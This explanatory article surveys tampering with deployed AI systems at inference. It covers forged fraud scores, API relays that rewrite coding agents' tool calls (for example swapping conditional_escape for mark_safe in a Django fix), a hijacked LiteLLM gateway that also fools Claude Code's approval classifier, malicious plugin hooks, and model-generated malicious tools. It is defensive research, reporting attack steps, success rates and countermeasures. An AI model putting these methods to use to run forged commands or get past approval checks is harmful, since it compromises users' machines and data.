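# Tampering with AI systems at inference and in their surrounding software

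## What surrounds a deployed model and where it can be tampered with

In a deployed AI system, the model is one program among several. Sensors or users supply data, preprocessing software converts the data into a form the model can take, the model computes an output, and other software turns that output into an action, such as braking a car or refusing a payment. Inference means using a trained model to produce an output from an input. Tampering at inference means interfering with any part of the system while it is in service. An attacker who does this can change the system's actions without fooling or retraining the model.

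*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025), a paper from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, describes the deployed model as a software component connected to sensors, data storage and other parts of a larger system. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, has a diagram of a similar arrangement, in which the model takes inputs from people, sensors and outside systems, and its outputs may go back to them or to others. Language models often also read stored documents and call external services through plugins.

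### One decision, step by step

For example, a bank might use a model, f, to screen card payments for fraud. Preprocessing software turns the amount, merchant, device and location in each payment request into a list of numbers, x. The model computes a score y = f(x) between 0 and 1, where a higher score means fraud is more likely. Postprocessing software rounds the score and writes it into the result field of a message. The payment program then chooses an action a = g(y), where the rule g blocks the payment if y is at least 0.80 and allows it otherwise.

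Suppose the model returns 0.93 for a fraudulent payment. Malware, which is code placed in a system to serve an attacker, overwrites the result field with 0.12. The payment program reads 0.12, finds it below the threshold, and lets the payment through. Because the model itself is unchanged, the bank's staff would measure the same accuracy as before if they reran their test data. They would also get the same results from robustness tests, which check how far the model's answer moves when somebody disturbs the input. If the bank keeps both records, the remaining trace is the mismatch between 0.93 in the model server's log and 0.12 in the payment program's log.

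The attacker could also get the same payment through by tampering with other points in the chain. Malware in the preprocessing software could change x, for instance by replacing an unfamiliar device with the customer's usual one, so that the model correctly scores a false description. Altered weights could change f so that it returns low scores for one merchant. Or the attacker could change g by raising the threshold to 0.95, so that the true score of 0.93 would no longer block the payment. Accuracy tests on the model check only f, and they would miss the altered weights unless the test data included that merchant.

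Researchers have tried the attack on x against real software. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of attacks on models that run on phones and similar devices, describes an experiment on 320 apps that used MLKit, a toolkit for adding machine learning to mobile apps. The experimenters injected code that changed image parameters during preprocessing and compromised 261 of the apps (81.56%). They needed no knowledge of the models inside. Smith and Ingram describe other variants. Tampering with normalisation, which rescales numbers to a common range, can skew the features the model relies on, and a compromised library can add noise to images or cut text short.

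Here f includes the model's settings as well as its weights. An early catalogue of machine learning risks by the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (2020) gave the example of sampling temperature, which sets how randomly a generative model chooses its words. Anyone who can secretly change such a setting after the developers finish evaluating the system can control how it behaves.

An agent is a program that lets a language model take actions by calling tools in a loop. Here, y is text that may contain a tool call, which is a structured instruction such as a shell command, and g is the agent software that executes it. A false fraud score at the bank lets one payment through, whereas a false tool call lets the attacker run any command the agent's permissions allow. The result of the action also becomes part of the next x, so one altered output can mislead the model in every later step.

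### Output integrity

Output integrity means that the output a system acts on is the one the model produced. The bank loses it when 0.93 becomes 0.12. The corresponding attack is entry ML09:2023 in the *Machine Learning Security Top 10* (2023), a list that the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) still marks as a draft. The entry describes an attacker who modifies a model's output to change the model's behaviour or harm the system around it. The first part of that description is imprecise, because the model behaves as before. In OWASP's example, an attacker with access to the output of a hospital's diagnostic model changes the diagnoses, and patients receive the wrong treatment. OWASP traces such attacks to missing authentication, weak checks on inputs and outputs, and too little logging, and it names fraud detection among the critical applications at risk.

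A second guide, the OWASP AI Exchange, sorts threats by the attacker's route. *Runtime conventional security threats*, its chapter on systems in service, separates attacks that arrive through the model's ordinary input from conventional break-ins that target an AI asset. One of these break-ins is "direct runtime model poisoning", which covers changes to a live model's parameters and the compromise of its input or output logic. OWASP's guidance therefore has two names for the rewritten fraud score, of which "output integrity attack" is more exact because the model's parameters are unchanged.

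Rewritten outputs are hard to notice. The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning thought that attackers would most commonly tamper with outputs by intercepting them on the way to the receiver, and that they would find it easy to hide because people tend to use an opaque model's output without much scrutiny. The bank's staff, who rely on the model for the score, have no independent way to see that 0.12 is wrong for a given payment.

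Some better-known attacks leave output integrity intact, because the system does act on what its model produced:

- An adversarial example is an input crafted so that the model itself errs. OWASP's *Threats through use* treats this under the name evasion and lists failing fraud detection as a possible impact. A fraudster using it would adjust the details of the payment until f itself returned 0.12.
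- Data poisoning corrupts the training data, so that the developers end up with a faulty f before the system goes into service.
- Prompt injection places instructions in text that a language model will read. Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026), in *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, explain that such a model receives its operator's instructions, the user's messages and retrieved documents in one shared stretch of natural language, where hostile content can influence what it does.

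The line between tampering and prompt injection is blurry. For example, an attacker may break into the database that supplies a language model's background documents and plant false information there. The effect on the model resembles prompt injection, but the attacker changed the model's input x through a break-in, so OWASP lists the attack under conventional threats, as "augmentation data manipulation".

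Catalogues of attacks on AI mostly leave output tampering to ordinary computer security. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy, defines its field as the study of attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning. Its index has entries for poisoning, evasion, prompt injection and model extraction, but none for changing an output after the model has produced it. It does note that the impact of an attack may also depend on weaknesses in the infrastructure. Kiribuchi and colleagues assume that protection against unauthorised network access is already in place.

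Work on the rest of the system has not filled the gap. *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) reports that research on attacks against models and research on failures of whole physical systems have largely developed apart. *Targeted Manipulation* (2025), a study of attacks on models of financial time series, observes that researchers concentrate on securing the model while developers assume that the software running it is safe. A typical deployment keeps the saved model and the prediction code in one software package. An attacker who can edit that package can alter inputs after the system's filters have checked them.

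### Where attackers stand and what they want

What an attacker can change depends on where the attacker has gained a position.

| Position | Access the attacker needs | What the attacker can change |
|---|---|---|
| Network path | Control of a machine that carries traffic between components | x on its way to the model, y on its way back |
| Host machine | The ability to run code or edit files on a computer in the system | Any of x, f, y and g that the computer handles |
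| Supply chain | The ability to alter a model file, library or update before the operator installs it | The same as on a host machine, once the operator installs the altered part |
| Physical vicinity | A place within range of a sensor or antenna, with no account on any computer | x, before it has become data |

Tampering on the network becomes a greater concern as operators rent models over the internet instead of running their own. In 2020, the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning warned that an attacker in the middle could tamper with data going to and from a remote machine learning component. Many agents now reach their model through a relay, a service that decrypts and forwards the traffic and can alter it. The relay's operator is therefore between the agent and the model by design.

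The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines supply chain compromise as the manipulation of AI components before deployment. It often puts malware on the host machine, possibly a trojan, which stays inactive until a trigger reaches it. A nearby attacker can jam a sensor or receiver by overwhelming the wanted signal with interference, or spoof it by sending a false signal that it accepts as real. Insiders don't need to break in, and OWASP counts them among the likely attackers.

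Security specialists usually sort attacks by whether they target confidentiality, integrity or availability, and *Security and Privacy*, a Carnegie Mellon textbook chapter, applies the same division to software with machine learning components. Tampering mostly targets integrity and availability. A false output may hide something, as in the bank case, or raise a false alarm. Smith and Ingram mention attackers who flood a system with false positives. This can help the attackers later, because people who receive too many false alarms begin to ignore the real ones.

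An attacker may also aim to make an AI component respond too slowly. Smith and Ingram describe attackers who do this by creating computational bottlenecks. A car at 100 kilometres per hour covers about 14 metres in half a second, so a correct warning that arrives half a second late may be useless.

When the attacker cuts off y, the outcome depends on how the engineers wrote g. If the payment program holds every payment until a score arrives, the system is fail-safe because it stops, though this angers customers. If the program fills in a default score of 0, the system is fail-dangerous because it keeps acting on false information. In that case, an attacker who can only interrupt the connection achieves as much as one who can rewrite the score.

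### Whether tampering is easier than fooling the model

Smith and Ingram argue that attacks on the AI part of a system by ordinary hacking are "often more practical to achieve" than the mathematical attacks that dominate the academic literature. Most of those attacks compute gradients. In the fast gradient sign method, a standard example from 2014, the attacker replaces the input x with

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL),

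where L measures how wrong the model's answer is, ∇ₓL gives the direction in which each part of the input would have to move to make the answer worse, and ε is a number small enough for the change to escape notice. The calculation requires the model's architecture and parameters. Without them, the attacker has to query the model again and again to estimate where its decisions flip. To write 0.12 into a result field, the attacker needs to know where the field is.

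Smith and Ingram qualify the claim with "assuming cyber access". They credit the point to a 2023 paper by Apruzzese and colleagues, "Real attackers don't compute gradients", and add that academic attacks on models may fail in real-world situations. They argue for the claim, but their survey doesn't compare costs or success rates. OWASP's risk scores support it slightly. OWASP rates both input manipulation and output tampering as easy to exploit, but it scores input manipulation as technically difficult and output tampering as moderate. It cautions that the scores fit only its sample scenarios.

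The condition matters because a fraudster who rewrites scores must first get into the bank's servers, whereas one who crafts adversarial payments can use a channel the bank opens to every customer. A comparison of the two attacks should include the difficulty of getting in, which may be very high for a well-run payment system and close to zero for an app on a phone the attacker owns. The experiment on 320 apps covers only what happens after entry.

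Allahbakhsh and colleagues argue, by contrast, that many attacks need no break-in. Their example is an AI assistant in a security operations centre, the office that watches an organisation's networks for intrusions. An attacker plants instructions in material that the assistant later retrieves, and the assistant downgrades a serious incident, so no human analyst hears of it, even though no server has been compromised. They therefore propose judging security along a chain that runs from computing resources, through the AI's behaviour, to the system's purpose, and counting an attack as successful if it defeats that purpose by any feasible route. Even so, they expect the compromise of resources to remain the most important route in many systems. The two positions are compatible, because Smith and Ingram's argument applies only to attackers who already have a foothold, for whom tampering is probably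 easier.

### Hashes, signatures and TLS

Much of the defence against tampering relies on a few cryptographic tools that make changes detectable rather than prevent them. Packt's *Integrity*, a section of a cryptography textbook, defines integrity as the ability to detect manipulation by unauthorised parties, because nobody can physically protect every channel. The attacker in such textbooks is usually a man-in-the-middle, who can read and alter the messages between two parties while both believe they are communicating directly.

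Packt's *What cryptographic guarantees does encryption provide?* stresses that encryption alone does not stop this attacker. Some ciphers combine the message m with a secret stream of bits k to give the ciphertext c = m ⊕ k, where ⊕ flips each bit of m where k has a 1. A man-in-the-middle who correctly guesses that m is "0.93" can replace c with c ⊕ m ⊕ m′, where m′ is "0.12". The receiver then decrypts the message to "0.12", even though the attacker never learned the key.

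A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. Changing one character of a model file gives a completely different hash, and no one knows a practical way to construct two files with the same SHA-256 hash. An operator can therefore check a downloaded model by comparing its hash with the one its developer published. This check doesn't help if the attacker can also replace the published hash.

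A digital signature closes that gap. The sender uses a secret key to compute a value from the message's hash, and anyone with the matching public key can verify who produced the message and that it is unchanged. Smith and Ingram recommend checksums (hashes used to detect changes) or signatures for models that an organisation obtains from others, and OWASP recommends hashes and signatures for model outputs. The bank's model server could sign each score together with the payment's reference number, and the payment program would reject the forged 0.12. Without the reference number, malware could reuse a genuine signed 0.12 from a harmless payment.

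Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the protocol that protects web traffic. When a connection opens, the server presents a certificate containing its public key, signed by a trusted authority, and proves that it holds the matching secret key. The two sides then agree on fresh keys for the session and use them to encrypt each block of data and attach a tag that the receiver checks. A man-in-the-middle therefore cannot pose as the server or change a block unnoticed.

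TLS protects the score only between the two ends of a connection. Malware on the payment server can read and rewrite the score after TLS has delivered it correctly. A relay holds a valid TLS connection on each side and can change the text in between without causing an error on either. A signature from the model server would reveal the change in both cases, as long as the program that computes g checks the signature and the attacker has not altered that program. The signature does not protect against a false x, because the server also signs scores computed from false descriptions of a payment.

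## Changing a model's answer before the software acts on it

To rewrite the answers an agent receives from its model, an attacker has to get between the two, and many users have already put a relay there. The user opens an account with the relay and replaces the model provider's address in the agent's settings with the relay's. For each request, the relay checks the user's credential, picks one of its own provider accounts, attaches that account's key, forwards the request, returns the response and counts the tokens for billing. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes this sequence and notes that the relay holds the full text of the prompt, the response and every tool result while it handles a request.

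The relay has this text because it is an endpoint of two separate TLS connections. The agent opens the first connection to the relay, so the relay holds the session keys and decrypts the request. It has to do this to read the model's name, which determines where the request should go, and to attach a different API key. It then encrypts the request again and sends it to the provider over the second connection. The response comes back the same way, so it is also plain text inside the relay. Because TLS protects each connection separately, the agent cannot tell from its connection to the relay whether the response matches what the provider sent.

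People accept this for ordinary reasons. A relay offers one key for many models, switches to another provider when one fails, is often cheaper, and works in regions where a provider doesn't sell directly. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined the 60 most-used applications on OpenRouter, a large commercial relay. A custom address made sense for 25 of them, and 23 of those let users supply their own credentials or address. The share among all agents may be lower, since every application on that list already sends traffic through a relay.

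### One altered argument

The response that an agent receives has two parts. The developer reads the first part, which is prose. The agent software executes the second part, so the agent's next action depends on it. This second part contains the tool calls, each with a tool's name and arguments, and a flag that indicates whether the model has finished.

An agent connected directly to the provider can run a command c without checking its origin, because c can only have come from the provider. An agent behind a relay also runs c without checking, although the relay could have changed it. If the relay substitutes a command c′ in the format the agent expects, the agent runs c′. Luo and colleagues write the missing check as auth_S(c) = 1, meaning that model S produced c. They call its absence the response-path integrity gap, which exists even when the relay is honest.

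In one case they traced from start to finish, a developer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to fix a bug in how Django, a popular framework for websites, joins pieces of text on a page. The model returns a tool call that edits a file. One line of the new text passes visitors' input through conditional_escape, a function that converts special characters so that a browser displays them instead of running them as code. The relay replaces that function's name with mark_safe, which marks the text as needing no conversion. It leaves the rest of the edit unchanged, including the comment that describes what the function does.

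Claude Code writes the altered file to disk. The unit tests pass because they check the page's behavior, not its security, and the agent reports a verified fix. The website now has a cross-site scripting flaw, which lets a hostile visitor submit text that runs as a program in other visitors' browsers. The researchers got the same result with all five models they tried.

A relay can also swap one tool for another, or add a tool call to a response in which the model refused to act. Each of these changes violates output integrity, as did the malware that rewrote the bank's fraud score, but here the attacker didn't have to break into anything.

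### What relays on the market do

*Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, April 2026) is the first systematic study of relays that tamper with agents' traffic. The researchers bought access to 28 relays on Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify-hosted shops, and collected 400 free ones from public communities.

*Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026), a blog post based on the paper's full text, describes how the researchers tested the relays. They opened an account on each relay and sent a coding agent's traffic through it from an isolated environment. They ran every tool call that came back and watched for network connections, file changes and unusual processes. A separate AI agent then classified the suspicious cases. A relay counted as injecting code only if it rewrote a tool call into a command or software package that an attacker controlled. The researchers also let bait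 pass through the relays, including credentials for Amazon Web Services (AWS) and the private key of a small Ethereum wallet.

| Behaviour | Paid relays (28) | Free relays (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Injected malicious code into a tool call | 1 | 8 |
| Injected code only under set conditions (included in the row above) | 0 | 2 |
| Used a planted AWS credential | 0 | 17 |
| Emptied the planted wallet | 0 | 1 |

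Two of the relays tampered with responses only under certain conditions. One started after 50 requests, so a user who tested it with a dozen would have seen nothing wrong. The other injected code only when the agent seemed to be running tool calls without asking for approval and the project was written in Rust or Go.

These counts don't show what share of all relays tamper with traffic. The researchers tested relays that were sold or posted publicly, mostly in Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and left out enterprise and invitation-only services. Two open-source templates account for most of the free relays. One injecting relay among 28 is also too few to compare paid relays with free ones. Even in a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true share between about 0.1% and 18%. The counts may also be too low, because some relays could have had triggers that the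 tests never set off, and a relay that copies a credential for later use leaves no trace in the response.

In November 2026, Wu, Zhao and colleagues reported a more reassuring result in *What the Middleman Delivers*. They tested 20 relays that sell access to GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both, and confirmed no injected code in 3,332 responses to requests for code and installation instructions. They caution that responses from the same relay may not be independent. If all the responses were independent, the true rate of injections this method would confirm would be below 0.09%, with 95% confidence.

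The two studies are compatible. Wu and colleagues chose relays with English-language websites that accept cards or PayPal and ask for a deposit of $15 or less. They sent single requests, ran none of the returned commands and planted no credentials. The relay that waited for an unsupervised agent on a Rust or Go project would probably have passed their test. For these reasons, Wu and colleagues advise against pooling their rates with those of Liu and colleagues.

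They did find relays that failed to deliver what the customer had asked for:

- Four relays returned tool calls although the request had switched tools off. There were 30 such calls, 24 of them from one relay, and all named a harmless dummy tool that the researchers had declared. None appeared when the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later. The calls could have come from the relay, from a model that ignored the setting or from a faulty conversion between formats.
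- Seven of the ten cheaper relays, and two of the ten that charged the official price or more, answered factual and reasoning questions differently from the official service for at least one model. With so few relays, the gap between the price groups could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The worst relay answered 41% of the questions for Claude Opus 5 correctly, against 100% for the official service. It may have substituted a cheaper model, but hidden instructions or changed settings could also lower the score.
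- Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests. Either they added hidden text to the prompt, which would be tampering with the model's input, or they inflated the count. The researchers could check the account balance at one of the five, and it had charged them for the extra tokens.

### Relays that somebody else takes over

An honest relay operator can lose control of the relay or pass traffic to a dishonest operator. Crosley repeats an example from Liu and colleagues in which a developer buys access from a reseller on Taobao. The reseller gets its keys from a larger aggregator, which sends the traffic through OpenRouter to the company that hosts the model. All four handle the full text, but the developer configured only the reseller's address and cannot see the other three.

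Liu and colleagues ran two studies of how traffic reaches people who shouldn't see it. In one, they deliberately leaked an OpenAI key on Chinese forums and in chat groups that relay operators use. Strangers generated 100 million GPT-5.4 tokens with it, and the traffic exposed more than seven sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The logs don't show whether a relay operator, an unrelated person or a longer chain of relays used the key.

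In the other study, the researchers set up badly secured relays as decoys on 20 domains and 20 internet addresses. The decoys drew more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts and later became part of working relay paths. They carried about 2 billion tokens and exposed 99 credentials across 440 Codex sessions. The researchers could have rewritten commands in all 440 sessions. In 401 of them (91%), the agent was already running tool calls without asking for approval, so nobody would have had to approve a rewritten command. The 91% figure covers only sessions that reached a badly secured relay, and Codex users in general may be more careful.

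Companies that run their own relay are exposed too. Many use LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that gives programs a single interface to more than a hundred providers. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* reports that a user with an ordinary account could combine several flaws to become an administrator and run code on the gateway's server. Obsidian reported the flaws in February 2026, and LiteLLM's developers finished fixing them in a release on 25 April. Separately, attackers reached LiteLLM's users in March 2026 through malicious versions of the package.

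Obsidian Security then demonstrated an attack through a captured gateway. The developer had connected Claude Code through the gateway and typed only "hello". The gateway replaced the provider's response with a forged tool call, and Claude Code ran it, which gave the attacker control of a command line on the developer's machine. Claude Code was in auto mode, where a classifier approves tool calls in place of the developer. The request to the classifier also went through the gateway, which altered the request so that the action appeared to be allowed.

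In August 2026, LiteLLM's developers published an advisory about another flaw. Crosley explains that any authenticated user could redirect an outgoing call to a server of their choice, and the gateway would send its own provider key with the call. Fixed versions had been available since 9 August. Attackers could redirect only their own calls, so the flaw alone would not let them rewrite other users' answers. It would still give them the kind of key that strangers used heavily in the leaked-key study.

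### How often an altered tool call succeeds

Luo and colleagues tested the attack on new-api, a widely used open-source relay, with three proprietary models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and two open-weight models (MiniMax-M2.5 and GLM-5.1). In their coding experiments, they checked each solution with public tests, which a developer would see, and a hidden security test. The attack is meant to produce code that passes the public tests but fails the hidden one.

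For realistic repairs, they used Django issues from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports. The results cover only the 12 of 18 issues where the relay could reliably force an insecure edit, which gave 60 cases across the five models. Under attack, the code failed the hidden security test in 69.0% of cases (95% confidence interval 57.6% to 77.4%), compared with 10.5% when the relay was honest. It passed the public tests in 51.7% of cases under attack, compared with 58.1% when the relay was honest. The paper's introduction wrongly describes the 69.0% as cases where the public tests still passed, since only 51.7% of cases passed those tests. The two figures imply that between 20.7% and 51.7% of cases passed the public tests but failed the security test.

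The evidence from APPS, a collection of programming exercises, is stronger. Each model was tested on 100 problems. With the attacking relay, 62.4% of solutions passed the public tests, compared with 65.4% with an honest relay. Of the solutions that passed under attack, 99.7% contained the weakness (95% confidence interval 98.5% to 100.0%), so about 62% of all tasks ended with weakened code that passed the tests. Honest runs never produced the weakness, and ordinary prompt injection produced it in 16.6% of cases.

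Two further benchmarks cover agents that do other kinds of work. In 949 cases from AgentDojo, which includes banking, travel and office tasks, the relay got its own tool call executed 72.5% of the time. The agent still completed the user's task in 50.3% of cases, compared with 11.4% under prompt injection, so the user had less reason to become suspicious. On the Agent Security Bench (ASB), which covers ten agent roles, the relay redirected the agent in 89.1% of tasks on average, compared with 42.6% for direct prompt injection. The relay's success rate ranged from 61.9% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 99.4% with MiniMax-M2.5.

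Luo and colleagues warn that the relay attack and prompt injection are not directly comparable. Prompt injection has to overcome the model's training to refuse, while the relay changes the answer after the model has produced it. The gap between 89.1% and 42.6% therefore shows that such training has no effect on changes made in the relay. It doesn't show that a relay attack is easier to carry out, since the attacker must first control a relay.

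In *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (July 2026), Fu, Li and colleagues tested whether the agents' own protections would stop a forged call. They wrote 400 malicious tool calls by hand, 100 each for running malicious code, writing buggy code, stealing private data and installing compromised software. They replayed recorded sessions of Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode on three programming tasks and inserted one malicious call at a random point in each run, for 1,200 runs per configuration.

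The agents blocked none of the injected calls in any of the ten built-in modes that Fu and colleagues tried, including some meant to be restrictive. Claude Code's plan mode is supposed to be read-only, but it enforces this by instructing the model, which has no effect on a call that the relay inserts. Other modes have a model review each action, but those review requests passed through the same relay, as they did in the LiteLLM demonstration. The injections also did little damage to the visible work, lowering the agent's success rate on programming tasks by 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points across four underlying models.

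The 0% blocking rate applies only to automatic protections. Fu and colleagues left out the mode in which a person approves each action because they wanted to measure the software alone. They also used only three tasks and ran each combination of task and malicious call once. Those limits matter more for the exact effect on task success than for the blocking rate, which was 0% because none of the agents checks where a tool call came from.

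### Why safety training and content filters miss the change

Safety training changes which text a model is likely to produce, but the relay alters that text afterwards. Even if the model would refuse to write insecure code, the relay can insert the insecure line itself. Switching to a better-behaved model therefore doesn't prevent the attack.

Filters on the agent's side can check whether the altered text looks harmful, but they can't compare it with what the model originally wrote. For example, the function mark_safe is a normal part of Django and appears in plenty of good code, so a filter can't determine from the altered text alone whether the model wrote it or an attacker added it. A relay can also make tampered text hard to distinguish from the model's own.

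Luo and colleagues tested several filters on the altered code from their experiments, with each filter set to flag at most 5% of unaltered responses. The best, a perplexity filter, flags text to which a language model assigns low probability, and it caught 30% of the changes on APPS and 9% on Django. A classifier built to recognise prompt injection caught 2% and 9%, and a rule-based policy checker caught none.

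Defences that restrict what the agent does had more effect but made it less useful. In tests on AgentDojo with Claude Opus 4.6, the attack succeeded in 74.6% of cases without a defence. Two methods that mark or repeat parts of the prompt reduced this to 52.0% and 52.9%. CaMeL, a stricter design in which the model writes a program for the agent to execute, reduced it to 14.5%, but the share of user tasks that the agent completed fell from 87.2% to 37.9%. When the relay put its action inside the program, the attack's success rate rose back to 50.1%. CaMeL is designed to contain prompt injection and assumes that the program itself comes from the model.

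### Checks on the user's own machine

Liu and colleagues tested three defences that users can install without help from a provider. The policy gate blocks any command that downloads from a domain, or installs a package, that is missing from an approved list. Anomaly screening scores each tool call for suspicious features, such as risky shell commands or unusually random arguments. The transparency log stores each request and response, with a hash of the response, so that investigators can later work out which sessions passed through a bad relay. Crosley reports these results from the paper:

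| Attack | Policy gate | Anomaly screening |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced command or download address | Blocked 100% | Flagged 89.0% |
| Replaced software package | Blocked 100% | Flagged 50.0% |
| Injection only under set conditions | Not measured | Flagged 50.9% |
| False alarms on honest calls | 1.0% | 6.7% |

The gate got its perfect score on attack samples that the researchers generated themselves. When they simulated an attacker who knew about the gate and hosted the malicious file on an approved domain, or had placed a script on the machine beforehand, every sample got through. They therefore describe the gate as a coarse filter for obvious cases. The gate also needs its package list, because checking only domains would allow a malicious package from the usual software registry. At a stricter limit of 1% false alarms, screening caught only 43.5% of replaced commands and almost none of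 the replaced packages.

When Fu and colleagues tested a similar list of approved domains and packages on their own 400 malicious calls, it blocked only 31% to 44%. The difference from 100% probably comes from the choice of attacks. A quarter of their samples introduce bugs into code, and such a change often contains no domain or package for the list to check. The swap from conditional_escape to mark_safe would pass for the same reason. Between 30% and 44% of the calls that the list blocked were harmless, so it would often interrupt developers.

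They also had a separate language model review the calls, this time over a direct connection to its provider instead of through the relay. It stopped between 39% and 64% of the malicious calls, depending on the reviewing model and the kind of injection, compared with 0% when reviews passed through the relay. This suggests that anyone who uses automatic review should give the reviewer its own connection. The review still had a serious gap, because calls that edit existing files never triggered it.

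None of these checks can prove that the model produced a given tool call. A signature from the provider or a relay sealed inside protected hardware could do so, but Liu and colleagues found no provider that protected its responses in this way. A signature would still leave the planted AWS credentials exposed, since a relay can copy secrets from a request before the model answers.

For now, a user can avoid the relay by connecting directly to the provider. Where that isn't possible, approving tool calls by hand should stop some attacks, such as an unexpected download in the middle of a bug fix. How many it would stop is unknown. Fu and colleagues excluded human approval from their tests, and Luo and colleagues inferred what developers would notice from test results and logs, without recruiting any.

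## Malicious add-ons, hooks and stored context in agent software

Connecting directly to the provider avoids the relay, but the model's answer still passes through software on the user's machine. The main program, often called a harness, runs the agent's loop. It uses the user's add-ons and files that store the agent's settings, instructions and notes. An attacker who controls any of these can change what the model reads or what the agent does with the model's answer.

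A tool is a program that the model can call. A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that the agent loads when a task needs it. A hook is a command that the agent runs automatically at a set moment, such as the start of a session. People who use a chatbot in a browser may also have extensions, which are small programs that can read and alter web pages.

| Part | What it can read | What it can change | Does the change survive a restart? |
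|---|---|---|---|
| Main program | All prompts, answers and tool results | All of these, and which tool calls run | Yes, if the attacker edits the program's files |
| Hook | Details of the event that sets it off, and files the agent can open | Files, settings and, at some moments, tool results | Yes, the agent reloads it with its settings |
| Tool or skill | Data the model passes to it, and files the agent can open | Its own results, the model's instructions and stored files | Yes, until the user removes it |
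| Browser extension | Text on the pages where it runs | The prompt box and the text on the page | Yes, until the user removes it |
| Memory, retrieval data and configuration files | Nothing, because they are data | What the model reads in later tasks | Yes |

*MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) explains that a tool usually doesn't see the user's prompt or the agent's earlier steps unless the model passes them along. But the tool inherits the agent's access to files, which often include the agent's memory and the user's passwords and API keys. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that a skill has the same authority as the agent itself. A malicious skill can therefore act through any account where the agent is logged in.

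### A hook that arrives in an update

Developers use hooks for chores such as formatting a file after each edit. In September 2026, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Blind Trust, the Bloody Thrust*, studied hooks that reach the user in an update to a plugin, which is a package of add-ons from a marketplace. Their attacker controls only the plugin's description, version number and hook settings. The attack has four steps:

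1. The attacker publishes a plugin that does what its description promises, and the user installs it. From then on, the agent trusts the plugin's name.
2. The attacker publishes a new version under the same name, with an added hook that runs a command of the attacker's choice.
3. The agent installs the update and registers the hook. In the researchers' demonstration, Claude Code loaded three new hooks without notifying the user or asking for approval.
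4. The chosen event occurs, and the agent runs the command. The model neither selects nor sees the command, so it has no chance to refuse.

The researchers wrote 40 attacks of ten kinds and ran them on 25 combinations of seven agents and five models or model services. A run counted as a success only if a separate check found the intended effect. Of the 1,000 runs, 770 succeeded, 34 partly succeeded and 196 failed, though no agent explicitly blocked an attack.

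| Agent | All attacks | Altering source code | Altering tool results the model reads | Making the attack persistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes | 92.5% | 100% | 77.8% | 91.7% |
| WorkBuddy | 90.8% | 100% | 88.9% | 100% |
| OpenCode | 90.6% | 81.3% | 66.7% | 100% |
| OpenClaw | 81.9% | 100% | 100% | 6.2% |
| OpenHarness | 71.7% | 75.0% | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| Codex CLI | 65.0% | 100% | 66.7% | 0% |
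| Claude Code | 52.5% | 6.2% | 33.3% | 6.2% |

Each agent had 120 or 160 runs overall but at most 16 for each kind of attack shown here, so the last three columns are rough estimates. All the rates apply only after the user has installed the plugin and the agent has received the update. Li and colleagues didn't measure how often either happens. They used synthetic files and credentials.

Switching the model made little difference for Codex CLI, OpenClaw and Claude Code, where the standard deviation between models was at most 2.5 percentage points. For the other four, it was between 4.5 and 9.6 points. Some hooks run only when the model calls a tool, and models differ in how often they do that.

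In a second experiment, on Claude Code, the researchers compared hooks that act directly with hooks that only insert malicious text for the model to follow. The direct hooks succeeded in 46 of 50 cases and the text-based hooks in 28 of 50. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to the text-based hooks working only if the model cooperates. That explains only part of the gap, because 12 of the 22 text-based failures were hooks that never started. The direct hooks' 92% success rate is far above the 52.5% for Claude Code in the main experiment. This difference probably comes from the choice of attacks, since the choice of model mattered little in the main experiment.

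The simplest remedy is to pin the plugin, keeping one version until somebody has reviewed the next. Pinning would have kept the new hook out, but it also delays security fixes and doesn't help if the first version is already malicious. Li and colleagues recommend that agents require user approval for each new or changed hook. In their analysis, the attack's success rate fell to zero when new hooks could not inherit the plugin's earlier approval. That result follows from the set-up and doesn't show how many users would approve a hook without reading it.

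Another remedy is least privilege, giving each program only the access it needs. Li and colleagues credit restrictions on network and file access for the lower success rates of persistence and remote control, which averaged 55.3% and 41.7% across the agents. Such restrictions offer less protection to files that the agent needs for its work, such as the source code that a coding agent has to edit. On Codex CLI, every attempt to alter source code succeeded, although no attempt at persistence did.

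Three scanning methods, applied before installation, together detected 21 of 40 malicious plugins. Microsoft Defender detected none, Semgrep (a code checker) detected 19, and a set of rules that the researchers wrote for hooks detected 20. None flagged any of 40 harmless plugins, but the researchers had written those harmless plugins themselves, and real ones may cause more false alarms.

### What scanners find in malicious tools

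Hu and colleagues tested scanners on a much larger collection, which they generated with a coding model. They defined 13 malicious behaviours. For each one, their MalTool system prompts the model for a function, runs it in an isolated environment and checks whether it has the intended effect. A data theft function, for example, passes only if a dummy server receives the planted data. MalTool also compares the structure of the code with earlier results and rejects near copies. After a rejection, it prompts the model again.

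The researchers collected 100 working functions for each behaviour, or 1,300 in total. MalTool succeeded with all seven safety-trained models they tried, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The commercial models cost between 1.3 and 3.3 cents per function. The researchers then inserted the functions into 5,727 real tools from public registries. They ran 130 of the modified tools by hand, and all of them did their advertised job and carried out the malicious behaviour.

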